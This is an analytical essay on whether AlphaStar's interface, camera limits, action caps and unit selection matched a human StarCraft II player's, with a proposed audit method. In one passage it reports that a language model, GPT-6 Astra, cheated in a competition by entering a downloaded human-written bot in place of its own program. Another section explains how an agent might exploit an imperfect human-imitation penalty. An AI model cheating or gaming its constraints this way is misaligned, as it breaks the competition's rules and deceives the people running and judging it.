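DeepMind then trained a version that had to choose when and where to move a camera. It could see details and aim actions only within the camera's view, although Vinyals said the agent still received a list of what it had built. MaNa played one live game against it and won. He kept threatening its base with a flying transport, and the agent moved its whole army back and forth in response while he built up immortals, heavy Protoss walkers that are strong against the stalkers the agent relied on.

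AlphaStar won all ten games with the raw interface and lost its only game with the camera. This doesn't show that the camera caused the loss, because the camera agent had trained for only seven days, while the agents that beat MaNa in December came from a 14-day run. Korzekwa points out that the agents that played TLO, with about as much training as the camera agent, lost 94% of their training games to the ones that later beat MaNa.

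That figure may exaggerate the handicap. The camera agent trained against a pool of existing strong opponents, and DeepMind estimated its matchmaking rating, a measure of skill, at over 7,000. The agents that beat MaNa were rated at nearly 7,000.

Korzekwa suspects that both the camera and the short training contributed. The agent seemed worse at handling events on opposite sides of the map and less willing to split its army, perhaps because it now had to remember whatever was off the screen. But the December agents may have had the same weakness, and MaNa may have found it only in his sixth game. David Silver, who led the project with Vinyals, also said it was hard to tell whether the camera, the shorter training or something else was responsible.

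DeepMind trained two agents for seven days against the same pool of opponents, one with the camera and one with the raw interface. A series between MaNa and each agent would have been a cleaner test of the camera's effect, because the camera would have been the main difference between the two. DeepMind instead compared the agents' ratings on an internal leaderboard, where the camera agent was almost as strong as the other.

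The leaderboard probably understates how much a limited camera hurts an agent against a person. The agents in the pool trained against opponents that could see everything, so they had little reason to learn to attack in two places just to divide an opponent's attention. A human professional would try that early on.

### The camera of October 2019

The version that reached Grandmaster had what Vinyals and colleagues call a "camera-like interface", which hid some, but not all, of what was outside the view.

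| | Inside the view | Outside the view |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own units | Full details, free selection | Full details, free selection |
| Enemy units that its own units can see | Full details, can be targets | Owner, position and display type only, can't be targets |
| Cloaked enemy units | On the agent's list | Not on the list |
| Places on the map | Can be targets | Can be targets for most commands, but not for new buildings |

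The game's programming interface has a "display type" field that marks whether a unit is in sight or only remembered. The agent's knowledge of a distant enemy was therefore close to what a player learns from a dot on the minimap. *StarCraft II: A New Challenge for Reinforcement Learning* makes the same division in its simplified picture of the game, where the minimap shows a unit's owner but only the screen shows its type and health.

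The interface restricted the agent much less with its own units. A player has to look at or select distant workers to see that they are hurt, but AlphaStar always had their exact health. It could also order any of them to retreat without moving the camera, even workers that no sensible player would have put in a group. The interface gave it some information that people have to infer or remember, such as how soon a visible enemy could fire again.

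*AlphaStar Unplugged* describes a similar camera in more detail. The agents in that paper also received the last known state of enemy buildings and a map that marked the same alerts a player sees on the minimap.

AlphaStar chose locations on a 256 × 256 grid, which was equally fine inside and outside the camera view. Vinyals and colleagues say this made it less accurate than a human inside the view and more accurate outside it. If the grid covers a map 200 units wide, each square is about as wide as one small soldier, and a person can click more finely than that on the main screen. Outside the view, a person has only the minimap, which is about 250 pixels wide on a common monitor. The agent's squares were hardly finer than those pixels, but it always hit the square it chose.

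The agent could attack a visible enemy by picking it from the list instead of aiming at a location, which reduced the handicap of the coarse grid in battle.

TLO thought the camera made a noticeable difference. He said that when he did several things at once, the agent no longer always caught all of them. This suggests that hiding the details of distant enemies had some effect, even though the agent could still see and command everything it owned.

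### How much the camera weakened the agent

Vinyals and colleagues also tested the interface separately, using agents that had learned only by imitating human games. Against the "elite" opponent built into StarCraft II, the agent with the camera won 87% of its games, and the one without it won 96%. This difference fits a warning by Świechowski and Ślęzak that realistic limits on attention may make an AI player less effective.

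This experiment is better evidence about the camera than the January match because it was designed to compare the two interfaces. It still doesn't show how much of the drop in performance came from seeing less and how much from having to learn an extra skill. The opponent was also fairly weak, around the level of a Gold-league human according to DeepMind, and the agents hadn't yet practised against other agents. After such practice, the two agents on DeepMind's leaderboard were nearly equal. An agent can perhaps learn to use a camera well enough to recover much of the loss, at least against opponents that don't try to exploit it.

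### Paying for camera movements

DeepMind counted every camera movement as one of the 22 actions AlphaStar was allowed, although most camera movements don't add to a player's APM. Pressing a control group's key twice to move the camera is an exception, since the game counts each press as a selection.

Whether camera moves count as actions greatly affects how much of the map an agent can watch. Suppose an agent has five places to watch and can move its camera at every step of the game, or 22.4 times a second, without using up actions. It could look at each place more than four times a second, which is almost as good as seeing the whole map. Under AlphaStar's cap, looking at each place once would use five of its 22 actions.

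Counting camera moves as actions was in one respect stricter than what people face. A player with control groups needs one input to move the view and two to give an order, whereas for AlphaStar a camera move counted as much as an order. But the agent had fewer reasons to move its view, as the next table shows. The table lists the inputs or actions needed for tasks outside the current view, excluding the one for moving the view back afterwards.

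| Task | Player with the aids | Player without them | AlphaStar, October 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the health of some workers | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Train a soldier | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Send an army to another distant place | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Attack one particular enemy with an army beside it | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Only the last task required AlphaStar to move its camera. If it moved the camera 30 times a minute, matching DeepMind's count of context switches, it had about 19 actions left for orders in every five seconds. If it moved the camera 100 to 200 times a minute, like the people in Vinyals's recordings, it had only about 5 to 14. The earlier figure of 16, which assumed that a quarter of the actions were camera movements, lies between these estimates.

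### An aided and an unaided camera limit

A camera limit modelled on a player who has the built-in interface aids would be tighter than AlphaStar's. The agent could still train soldiers at home during a battle, or send a distant army across the map, but only through control groups it had saved. It would have to move the camera to select anything else. Its own off-screen units would appear only as dots on the minimap until it selected them. It would still receive alerts, since the game gives them to every player automatically.

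PySC2 already has an option that limits the raw interface's data to the current camera view. Handling the stored groups would take more work, because the software would have to track what is in each group and refuse any other off-screen selection.

A limit modelled on a player without the aids is simpler to program. The agent could select only units in view, so it would have to move the camera before every order to a distant barracks. It should still be able to send selected units to a point on the minimap, because that takes a person one click and no preparation. The January prototype could target only places in view, which made it more restricted than any human player in this respect.

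Either limit also has to specify the size and shape of the view, and who moves the camera. The simplified screen in DeepMind's research software shows the map from directly above, whereas a player's view is tilted, so an agent using it sees slightly more at the front and less at the back than a player does. In *Two-Bridge*, the software keeps the camera centred on the agent's units at every step, which is itself an aid. That works for a single squad, but it would not help an agent that has to defend three bases.

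Counting camera movements doesn't account for the time people need to take in a new screen. To train a soldier at its base without control groups, an agent moves the camera there, gives the order and moves the camera back. At AlphaStar's average pace of one action every 370 milliseconds, this takes about 1.1 seconds, which seems reasonably close to human speed. A faster agent could do it in three game steps, or about an eighth of a second, and hardly lose sight of the battle. A short minimum time between camera movements would prevent this, but a cap on actions per second wouldn't, because the sequence takes only three actions.

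## Giving the agent the player's own controls

Researchers can make the agent operate control groups and camera shortcuts itself, instead of estimating how much they are worth. DeepMind and Blizzard released an interface of this kind in 2017, but AlphaStar didn't use it.

### The feature-layer interface

*StarCraft II: A New Challenge for Reinforcement Learning* introduced an interface that gives the agent two stacks of small grids instead of the picture a player sees. Each grid, or feature layer, shows one property of everything in view, such as who owns each unit or how much health it has. One stack covers the current screen, and a coarser one covers the minimap. The agent also gets the information shown in the game's panels, including the minerals in stock and the commands available to the selected units.

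The agent acts by choosing one of about 300 functions and filling in the details. To select units, it gives two opposite corners of a rectangle and specifies whether the units inside replace the current selection or join it. Other functions store and recall control groups or move the camera.

The researchers played the game through these layers themselves and found that a grid of 64 by 64 squares was fine enough to select a single zergling. On a monitor 1,920 pixels wide, each square would be 30 pixels across. The agent therefore aims more coarsely than a person with a mouse, but its pointer moves instantly and always hits the square it chose.

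The interface also merges some inputs. To queue a move order, a player presses M, holds Shift and clicks on the destination. The agent calls one function that specifies the destination and whether to queue the order. The agents in the paper acted once every eight game steps, which the paper equates to about 180 APM. At 22.4 steps a second, this is exactly 168 function calls a minute. An agent that alternated between selecting units and sending them somewhere would give 84 orders a minute, and the game would show 252 APM because it counts a command with a target as two actions. The aided player described earlier gives 150 orders a minute with 300 inputs.

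Copying the human controls kept the game as Blizzard designed it and was meant to help agents learn from recordings of people playing. The first agents reached a novice's level on small exercises, such as walking a soldier to a marker, but made no significant progress in the full game. According to Liu, they couldn't beat even the easiest built-in opponent.

### An agent that learned to use control groups

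Michał Opanowicz, a student at the University of Wrocław, got further in 2021 using one home computer with a consumer graphics card. His bachelor's thesis, *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents*, describes an agent that plays Protoss on a single map through the feature layers. The agent first learned from about 18,000 recorded games to predict what people would do next. Preparing the recordings took two days, and training took about seven.

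The network receives the ten control groups as a table with one row for each. The row gives the number of units in the group and the type of the unit that joined it first. Opanowicz also added, as a hint, the groups that the imitated player had in the middle of the game.

He found that using the groups was "very hard to learn" for the network and had a large influence on its play. He therefore built a shortcut that passes the table directly to the part of the network that chooses a group. That part compares the groups by their contents, so their order shouldn't matter. This is sensible because one player may keep the main army on 1 and another on 4, and a network that had only learned to press 1 would often select the wrong units.

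At each turn the network chooses one of 573 actions, then how long to wait before the next one, then any details the action needs, such as which group to recall. The waiting times come from the human recordings, so the agent acts at a roughly human pace without a fixed rate cap. Opanowicz did make the camera easier to control. People often scroll by holding the pointer at the edge of the screen, which would appear to the agent as a long chain of small movements, so he kept only the last position in each chain.

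The agent then practised against the game's built-in opponents. The table shows its wins in 100 games against each, as a range across the three enemy races. The last column is for the most consistent of three training methods.

| Built-in opponent | After imitation | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| Very Easy | 88–95 | 98–100 |
| Easy | 61–66 | 98 |
| Medium | 17–25 | 54–72 |
| Hard | 0–5 | 1–6 |

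Another method produced an agent that attacked early with waves of basic soldiers and won 24 of 100 games against the Hard Zerg opponent. Opanowicz estimates that a person needs several hours' experience of the genre to beat Medium. Two opponents above Hard don't cheat, and AlphaStar, after training only by imitation and playing with its camera, beat the stronger of them in 87% of games.

The controls don't account for that whole gap, since DeepMind had far more computing power. Opanowicz didn't train a version without control groups, so his results can't show how much the groups helped. They do show that a small network using a player's controls can learn to play the full game at about a beginner's level.

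### Why AlphaStar used the raw interface

In an interview with Groot (2018), *Checking in with the DeepMind StarCraft II Team*, Vinyals described the appeal of giving an agent the screen and telling it, "Here is the mouse and a keyboard." By that December, AlphaStar was reading its units from a list and could freely select any of them. Asked in the January 2019 online Q&A about an agent that used pixels and physical mouse and keyboard actions, Vinyals replied that there were no current plans for one.

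Dropping the camera saved computing time. Vinyals thought the list gave the same information as the screen, arranged by unit instead of by position. Lists are also much easier for a network to learn from, which mattered to Choi, who designed much of the interface.

Liu quantified the difference for a simple exercise in which a Protoss agent builds up its economy at the start of a game. To place a building with human controls, the agent has to move the camera, select a worker and choose a site. Liu allows five functions and 65,536 positions at each of the three steps, which makes about 3.5 × 10^16 possible sequences. With the raw interface, the agent needs one action, chosen from about 17 million. The comparison overstates the difficulty of the human controls a little, because many of those sequences have the same result and the agent chooses one step at a time. Still, the agent has to get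 all three steps right to place a building, and an untrained agent will seldom do that by chance.

Liu complains that DeepMind solved an easier problem than the one it set in 2017 and said little about the change. The raw interface also makes the work harder to apply to other software, most of which has a screen and accepts mouse input but doesn't provide a list of everything in it. That seems a fair criticism of AlphaStar as a step towards general-purpose agents, though it matters less to someone who only wants to study StarCraft strategy.

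### A mouse that takes time to move

Even the feature-layer interface spares the agent the effort of using a mouse. Liu points out that a player has to move the pointer to a unit and then to its target, while AlphaStar selects the unit and gives it a target at once. A player can also miss the intended unit, for instance when flying units hover over a soldier.

Commenters in the debate about AlphaStar proposed several remedies. One would make hurried clicks inaccurate, so that a click a tenth of a second after the last one landed at random over a wide area. Another suggested borrowing Fitts's law, a formula from research on human movement that predicts how long a person takes to point at something. In its usual form,

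T = a + b · log₂(D/W + 1)

where T is the time, D is the distance to the target, W is the target's width, and a and b are constants measured for the person and the device.

Suppose, for illustration, that a is 0.1 seconds and b is 0.15. A player wants to pull three hurt soldiers out of a battle. Each soldier is 30 pixels wide and 100 pixels from the next, and the safe spot is 400 pixels away and 100 wide. Moving from the safe spot back to the first soldier takes about 0.68 seconds, each of the other two soldiers takes 0.42, and the final click takes 0.45. The whole retreat takes nearly two seconds, so the player can order two or three retreats in five seconds, while a cap of 25 inputs in the same time would allow six.

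If the soldiers are already in a control group, the player selects them by pressing a number key with the other hand, and the mouse only has to travel to the destination. At 0.45 seconds a click, the player can give eleven orders in five seconds, close to the cap of twelve. A mouse model therefore hardly slows a player who has the right groups ready, but it more than halves what a player can do by clicking on individual soldiers. Counting inputs understates the benefit of control groups, because they save mouse travel as well as clicks.

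A researcher would have to make new recordings of good players to measure a and b, because StarCraft II's own recordings store commands but not the path of the mouse between them. One commenter on LessWrong expected an agent with a virtual mouse to end up playing much as AlphaStar did but to learn more slowly, and thought there might be a way to impose the same constraint with less computation. One such way would be to keep the agent's usual actions but delay each one by the time the mouse movements would have taken.

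### Language models that leave the controls to code

Many recent StarCraft II agents use language models, and some of these have moved further from the player's controls. In *JEV-Star* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 sets long-term goals, and a faster model called JEV chooses from a list of commands such as training a unit, expanding or attacking. Ordinary game code then finds a site for each building and gives the individual orders. It also distributes the workers automatically.

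The system won all four of its games against built-in opponents that don't cheat, including two against the strongest of them. It lost to the next one up, which gets extra vision. JEV could make at most one request a second. In the four wins, it chose to wait in 1,955 of its 2,871 decisions and issued commands in the other 916, or about 17 a minute over 53 minutes.

A cap based on human speed would not restrict such an agent, but the figure doesn't mean that it won with 17 key presses a minute, because one attack command can set a whole army moving and the code does the clicking. In that respect JEV-Star is closer to a Stormgate player with BuddyBot than to a StarCraft II player with control groups. In separate tests of small battles, JEV chose an order for each unit while the game was paused. The combined system still won only 7 of 105 battles, so lack of speed wasn't the problem there.

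EpicStar, the agent in *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026), also uses code to turn its choices into in-game procedures. Its developers removed some overly specific routines from the attack and defend commands so that the model could use those commands more flexibly, which also left a little more of the play to the model.

Language models can get closer to the player's own controls. *LLM-PySC2* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2025) gave them access to all the functions in DeepMind's research software, so they can use control groups. How fast a model acts depends on the agent built with it. *AVA* (Ma, Fu and colleagues, 2025) supplied images of the game, and models that can read images won 75 to 90% of the time without special training. But the software also offers text descriptions and structured data, so an agent that receives a picture isn't necessarily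 limited to what the picture shows.

In McPheeters's StarSkirmish competition, the models write programs and don't use the controls themselves. Kotzer (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* that in October 2026, GPT-6 Astra downloaded a leading bot that a person had written in 2020 and entered it instead of its own program. McPheeters restored the model's earlier code and let it continue.

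### Agents with a screen, mouse and keyboard

Some agents for other games do use the player's controls. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent whose only input from the game is video. It can press any of 96 keyboard keys, click the mouse and move it, so in principle it can use any aid that a game assigns to those keys. However, it sends its actions in chunks, and one decision can contain several presses.

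*SAG-Agent* (2025) plays strategy games from screenshots, using a simulated mouse and keyboard. Other software first finds the clickable objects on the screen, so that the model does not have to consider every pixel. Once the model chooses an object, the software calculates the object's centre and clicks there. The agent uses a player's controls, but with help in aiming that no player gets.

*VideoGameBench* (2025) lets models click, drag, type and hold keys such as Shift and Ctrl, which is everything a player needs to draw selection boxes and set control groups. A model moves the mouse by giving a pixel position, so the cursor has no travel time. To check that the interface wasn't the obstacle, the researchers played through it themselves, with only the latest frame to look at and a fixed delay. They reached the first checkpoint in two games that need quick reactions. DeepMind's researchers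 had done much the same with their feature layers. This is a good precaution, because an agent's failure means little if a person would also fail with the same controls.

### The proposed League of Legends match

Musk's proposed match for Grok 5, a model from his company xAI, would go further, because the model would watch the monitor through a camera. Under the terms in his post, which *TLoL* (2025) reproduces, the model could see no more than a person with 20/20 vision would, and its reaction time and click rate could be "no faster than human".

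T1, the reigning League of Legends world champions, accepted Elon Musk's challenge to play against Grok. TweakTown's *Elon Musk challenges the best League of Legends team to vs Grok* reported that the game's developer, Riot Games, was interested too. According to PC Gamer's *A Grok update was apparently delayed*, an xAI team was working on teaching Grok the game in late 2025. But International Business Times' *Elon Musk's Grok AI vs Faker* reported that nobody had confirmed a date as of April 2026, and by early December there was still no report that the match had taken place.

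The conditions are stricter than AlphaStar's but leave several details unspecified. News reports disagree about which human player sets the limits. Sheep Esports wrote of average human capabilities and International Business Times of a professional's speed, whereas Musk's post specified neither. A limit on clicks, taken literally, also wouldn't cover key presses, which League of Legends players use for most of their abilities. 20/20 vision describes how sharply a person sees at the centre of their gaze. A camera can be equally sharp across the whole monitor, so the organisers would have to blur most of the picture to match a human eye.

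| System | What it receives | Aids it can use | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents of 2017 | Feature layers | Control groups, standing orders, camera moves | One function every eight game steps |
| Opanowicz's agent | Feature layers | The same | Waiting times learned from people |
| *JEV-Star* | Structured data | None directly; code gives the orders | One request a second, for commands only |
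| *SIMA 2* | Video | Anything on 96 keys and a mouse | How often it gets a new frame |
| *VideoGameBench* | Screen images | Anything on the mouse and keyboard | The model's own response time |
| Grok 5, proposed | A camera's view of the monitor | Not announced | Human reaction time and click rate |

### Pressing keys quickly and pressing them well

An agent given the player's controls would still need a rate cap, as AlphaStar did, because the controls alone don't slow it down. If the agent could use one feature-layer function at every game step, it would use 1,344 a minute. Alternating between recalling a group and sending it somewhere would let it give 672 orders a minute, more than four times as many as the aided player.

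However, the cap would be much easier to set. A researcher could go through the 300 or so functions once and write down how many inputs each replaces, such as one for recalling a group and two for a move order (M and a click). The researcher could then limit the agent to 25 inputs in five seconds, the same as the player.

The drawback is that a match then tests the agent's planning and its use of the controls together. If the agent loses, it may have planned badly, or it may have had a good plan and sent the wrong group. Human players have the same problem, so this is acceptable in a fair match. To separate the two skills, a researcher could train the same network with both sets of controls and compare the results. DeepMind did this for one part of the interface when it tested AlphaStar with and without the camera. A similar test with control groups would show how much of an agent's weakness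 comes from handling them badly.

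## Checking the limits in play

An agent can obey its rate cap and camera limit and still do things its reference player couldn't. The only way to find out whether it does is to examine its games. DeepMind's 2019 trial on Battle.net is the best example, because AlphaStar played hundreds of games against ordinary players and DeepMind published the recordings.

### The Battle.net trial

Blizzard's *DeepMind Research on Ladder* announced the trial in July 2019. Players in Europe could opt in by clicking an in-game button, and most did. The normal matchmaking system paired players with AlphaStar, and the games affected their ratings as usual. The agent played anonymously because DeepMind wanted opponents to use their normal mix of strategies.

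DeepMind entered three versions for each race. The first had only learned to imitate human games, the second had also practised against other agents for 27 days, and the third for 44 days. They played 30, 60 and 30 games per race respectively, or 360 in all. The final version won 61 of its 90 games. Vinyals and colleagues chose the number of games with advice from Blizzard and professional players, who thought 60 were enough to estimate a rating to within 50 points.

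The trial was a good test of AlphaStar's strength, but an agent with an unfair advantage can also earn a high rating, so the rating can't show whether AlphaStar's limits matched a human's. The recordings are more useful for that. As Korzekwa explains, a StarCraft II recording lists the commands each player gave, and the game reproduces the whole match from that list. Anyone can compare those commands with the limits the developers announced.

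Blizzard said that AlphaStar could move units only to places within its camera view, but according to Vinyals and colleagues, only certain actions, such as placing a building, had to be within the view. Blizzard had warned that the plans might change, which may explain the difference. Someone could settle the matter by checking where the camera was at each move order. A single order to a place outside the view would show that the limit Blizzard described wasn't in force.

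Limits on information are harder to check because a recording contains the agent's orders but not the data it received. An outsider would need the interface's code or logs to check them. Blizzard said AlphaStar received no information about its opponent outside the camera view, but according to the paper, it did receive a few basic details.

### How players recognised AlphaStar

AlphaStar stayed anonymous for about 50 games of the second version's run. In *Where's AlphaStar?*, Gong (2019) reported that Reddit users suspected three accounts whose names were rows of capital I's and small l's, which look almost the same in the game. Two of the accounts had each won 53 of 60 games, and the third had won 52. Many people use such names to hide their identity, but the recordings of these accounts contained no control groups.

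Korzekwa noticed the same absence in other suspected games. Lowko's opponent had also flown workers into his base to attack his units, and lifted its buildings off the ground when it had clearly lost. According to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, players also noticed that the three accounts had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period. DeepMind then spread the final version's games over several accounts and switched between them regularly.

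AlphaStar played through a programming interface that let it specify units directly, so it had no control groups to record. One Reddit user correctly attributed their absence from recordings to the interface, but mistakenly suggested that AlphaStar had used them. Peters and colleagues later found no control groups in the published games either.

A lack of control groups is suspicious only in a strong player, since beginners hardly use them. Players also suspected opponents of being AlphaStar on much weaker evidence. In *AlphaStar in the Ladder*, a thread on Blizzard's forum, a Gold-league player thought that two of their first five opponents were AI, one of them because it almost never clicked more than once per command. Meeting AlphaStar twice in five games would have been very unlikely, since it played only 360 games on a server with about 90,000 ranked players.

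The recordings prove that AlphaStar could reach a high rank without control groups, but not that it gained anything from selecting units freely. Suppose one agent always sends its whole army to the same place, and another picks three hurt soldiers out of its army twice a second. Neither uses a control group, but a person could easily match the first agent's selections and couldn't match the second's. So an auditor has to look at which units received each order.

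### The effect of training on human games

Vinyals and colleagues say that AlphaStar doesn't seem to exploit its free selection and precise off-screen aim, "because of the human prior", the influence of the human games it learned from.

There are good reasons to expect some influence. The agent first learned to predict what people did in 971,000 recorded games, including which units they selected, so it started with selections that people had made. When it later practised against other agents, it received a penalty whenever its action probabilities differed from those of the version that imitated people, and rewards for following strategies from human games.

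Vinyals and colleagues tested these parts of the training in a simplified setting. An agent that learned without human games reached an Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) of 149, while one that started from human play reached 1,020. Adding the penalty raised the rating to 1,400, and adding the human strategies raised it to 1,540. The penalty affected what the agent learned, but the ratings don't show how the agent selected units.

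A penalty makes inhuman selections less likely without ruling them out. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, studied agents that maximise a reward but pay for departing from a model that imitates trusted humans. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(π‖β) = Σ π(a) · log₂(π(a)/β(a))

where π(a) is the probability that the agent takes action a, and β(a) is the probability that the imitating model gives to it.

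The model may wrongly predict what people would do in situations its training data doesn't cover well. For example, people might never select three hurt soldiers from a certain kind of crowded fight because it takes too many clicks. If the training data contains few such fights, the model might still give that selection a probability of 1%. An agent could then make the selection 1% of the time without being penalized, although a person would never make it.

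An agent that always makes the selection incurs a penalty of log₂(1/0.01), or about 6.6 bits, each time. Doing so 20 times in a decisive battle adds up to about 133 bits. AlphaStar took about 1,600 actions in a ten-minute game, so the penalty would average less than a tenth of a bit per action. Whether the agent learns to make the selection anyway depends on how heavily the developers weight the penalty relative to winning.

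Cohen and colleagues prove their main result for an ideal imitator, and AlphaStar's imitator was not ideal. They also say the systems of 2024 were too weak to fail exactly as the theory predicts, though they did find signs of the problem when they trained a language model with such a penalty. Their work doesn't show that AlphaStar exploited free selection, but it is a reason to measure the agent's selections instead of relying on the human prior.

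Vinyals and colleagues don't report such a measurement, and the other evidence is mixed. Liu's example of AlphaStar withdrawing injured workers one by one counts against their claim. Scientific American also reported that players who watched the recordings saw actions that would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, for a person. Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer, a professional player who advised DeepMind, said in its October announcement that AlphaStar's strategies and style were "entirely its own". His comment was about strategy, but it suggests that the human games didn't keep the agent close to ordinary human play in every respect.

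The published games would allow a direct test of the claim about the human prior. For every order in a battle, a researcher could work out the fewest inputs a person would need to select the units that received it, and then compare the counts for AlphaStar and its opponents. The opponents are in the same recordings, so the researcher wouldn't need a separate sample of human games. If a person could make AlphaStar's selections with about as few inputs as its opponents' selections, the claim would be well supported.

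### The professional player's statement

The paper refers readers to a statement by TLO for evidence that AlphaStar didn't exploit its extra abilities. He calls the agent's control precise but not superhuman, and says the new limits made it feel very different from the version shown in January. Overall he found it very fair, though he expected that some differences between AlphaStar and people would be unavoidable.

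TLO's expert testimony is useful because a professional can notice that an opponent's play upsets the balance of the game even when its action rate looks normal. But as an adviser and co-author, he was partly judging his own work. He also knew what he was playing against, unlike the opponents on Battle.net.

TLO's statement is decent evidence that the games felt balanced, but weak evidence about free selection. He doesn't mention how AlphaStar selected units, and a player can't see an opponent's selections during a match, only how the units move. He also says that the agent's control wasn't on a level "that a human couldn't theoretically achieve", which is a lenient standard. A person could in theory pick out the right three soldiers once, but would struggle to do it twenty times in one battle.

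In DeepMind's announcement, MaNa said that the caps and the camera made for compelling games, which is also a comment on the overall impression. A better test would be to show recordings to professionals who weren't involved in the project, without telling them which player was the agent, and ask them to mark any selection they couldn't have made that quickly.

### How much the cap affects strength

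Vinyals and colleagues also measured how strong the agent was under different caps on its action rate. The table converts their percentages into numbers of actions, with AlphaStar's normal cap of 22 actions as 100%.

| Cap | Actions in five seconds | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 1,145 |
| 25% | 5.5 | 1,419 |
| 50% | 11 | 1,536 |
| 100% | 22 | 1,540 |
| 200% | 44 | 1,411 |
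| None | No limit | 1,392 |

The setting was much simpler than the Battle.net trial. Every game was Protoss against Protoss on one map, training was shorter, and DeepMind left out the special opponents it normally trained to find the main agent's weaknesses. The paper doesn't say outright that DeepMind trained a separate agent under each cap. But it attributes the lower ratings under looser caps to agents focusing on unit control and neglecting strategy, which makes sense only if they had trained under those caps.

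The paper gives the chance that one agent beats another as 1/(1 + e^(−d/400)), where d is the difference between their ratings. By this formula, the agent with the normal cap would beat the agent with a quarter of that cap about 57% of the time. Its chances against the agent with half the cap would be almost exactly even.

This suggests that the choice between an aided and an unaided reference might affect an agent's strength less than one would expect from the argument over it. The earlier players gave 150 orders a minute with control groups and 100 without, or 12.5 and 8.3 every five seconds. AlphaStar's cap also covered camera movements, and allowing 30 of those a minute raises the totals to 15 and about 11. These are 68% and 49% of AlphaStar's cap, and the ratings hardly change in that range. Without the camera allowance, the lower cap falls to 38%. Judging by the ratings on either side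 of that level, this would lower the agent's rating by about 60 points, and the agent with the higher cap would win about 54% of the games between the two.

The experiment changed only how many actions the agents could take. They could presumably select units freely under every cap, so the ratings don't show how much free selection helped. An agent that can give few orders might depend on it more, because each order has to go to the right units. The results could also differ for Zerg, which has larger armies, or against people who attack in several places to divide the agent's attention.

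The lower rating at 200% suggests that judging a cap by results can be misleading. If an agent loses a lot, its developers may conclude that the cap is too tight, when it is actually loose enough to have harmed its training.

### A worked audit

Suppose the developers of a new Terran agent want a fair match against experts. They model its limits on an aided player who makes 300 inputs a minute, and ask an outside auditor to check those limits. The agent and all figures for it and the experts are invented.

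Volz and Naujoks recommend that researchers describe an agent's interface and constraints in as much detail as possible, so the developers begin by declaring both.

| Item | Declared limit |
|---|---|
| Aids credited | Hotkeys, control groups, rally points, queues, autocast and key repeat |
| Selection | Any set of units, as a substitute for control groups |
| Counting rule | Each order or camera movement is one action; repeated production commands are free |
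| Rate cap | 12 actions in any five seconds |

The cap is based on the player's 25 inputs in five seconds, with each order taking two inputs. The auditor collects the agent's action logs, recordings of its games, and recordings of experts playing the same race, and gets these results.

| Check | Agent | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Most actions in any five seconds | 12 | Not applicable |
| Most orders in five seconds of combat | 11 | 13 |
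| Different sets of units commanded per minute of combat | 65 | 14 |
| Inputs a person would need for the agent's busiest five seconds | 38 | 25 allowed |
| Camera movements per minute | 32 | 36 |

The auditor checks the cap by moving a five-second window through each game, because fixed blocks could split a burst and hide it. The combat peak looks fine because it falls within the 8 to 15 orders estimated from Korzekwa's figures.

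The first sign of a problem is that the agent commands more than four times as many different sets of soldiers as the experts do. The auditor doesn't count a set as new just because one of its soldiers has died, so casualties alone don't raise the total. The difference doesn't prove that the agent did anything a person couldn't, because a player can also drag boxes around many different clumps of soldiers.

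The auditor therefore counts the inputs a person would need to give the orders the agent gave in its busiest five seconds. Three of the 11 orders went to whole groups and would take two inputs each. Each of the other eight went to three soldiers scattered through a crowd and would take four inputs. The total is 38 inputs, 50% more than the reference player can make in that time, although the agent stayed within its declared cap.

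Scrolling leaves chains of small camera movements in human recordings. Opanowicz merged these chains, and *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* adds that DeepMind did the same for AlphaStar. The auditor has to merge them when counting the experts' camera movements too. Peters and colleagues found an average of only 8.42 screen movements a minute across all leagues, whereas Vinyals's remarks about recorded games imply 100 to 200. Differences in skill can hardly explain such a gap, so the two figures probably measure different things. The auditor should use the same program to count camera movements for both sides.

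The auditor still doesn't know whether free selection helped the agent win, so the developers train a second version without it, for as long as they trained the original. This version has to store its own control groups and select anything else with boxes or clicks, and each input counts toward a limit of 25 in five seconds. Imposing these rules on the original without retraining it would be unfair, because it has never practised storing a group.

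Each version then plays 400 games against the same opponents. The original wins 62% and the second version wins 48%. The difference of 14 percentage points is about four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. If each version played only 30 games, as many as the final AlphaStar played with each race, the same difference would be only slightly larger than its standard error and could easily be due to chance.

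Some of the drop might come from the difficulty of learning to use control groups. To find out, the developers train a third version that can still select any units directly, but each selection counts as the number of inputs a person would need to make it. This version has no new controls to learn. If it also wins about 48% of its games, the original's advantage came mostly from selecting units with fewer inputs than a person needs. If it wins about 60%, the second version was probably just bad at using its groups, and the saved inputs mattered much less than the count of 38 suggested.
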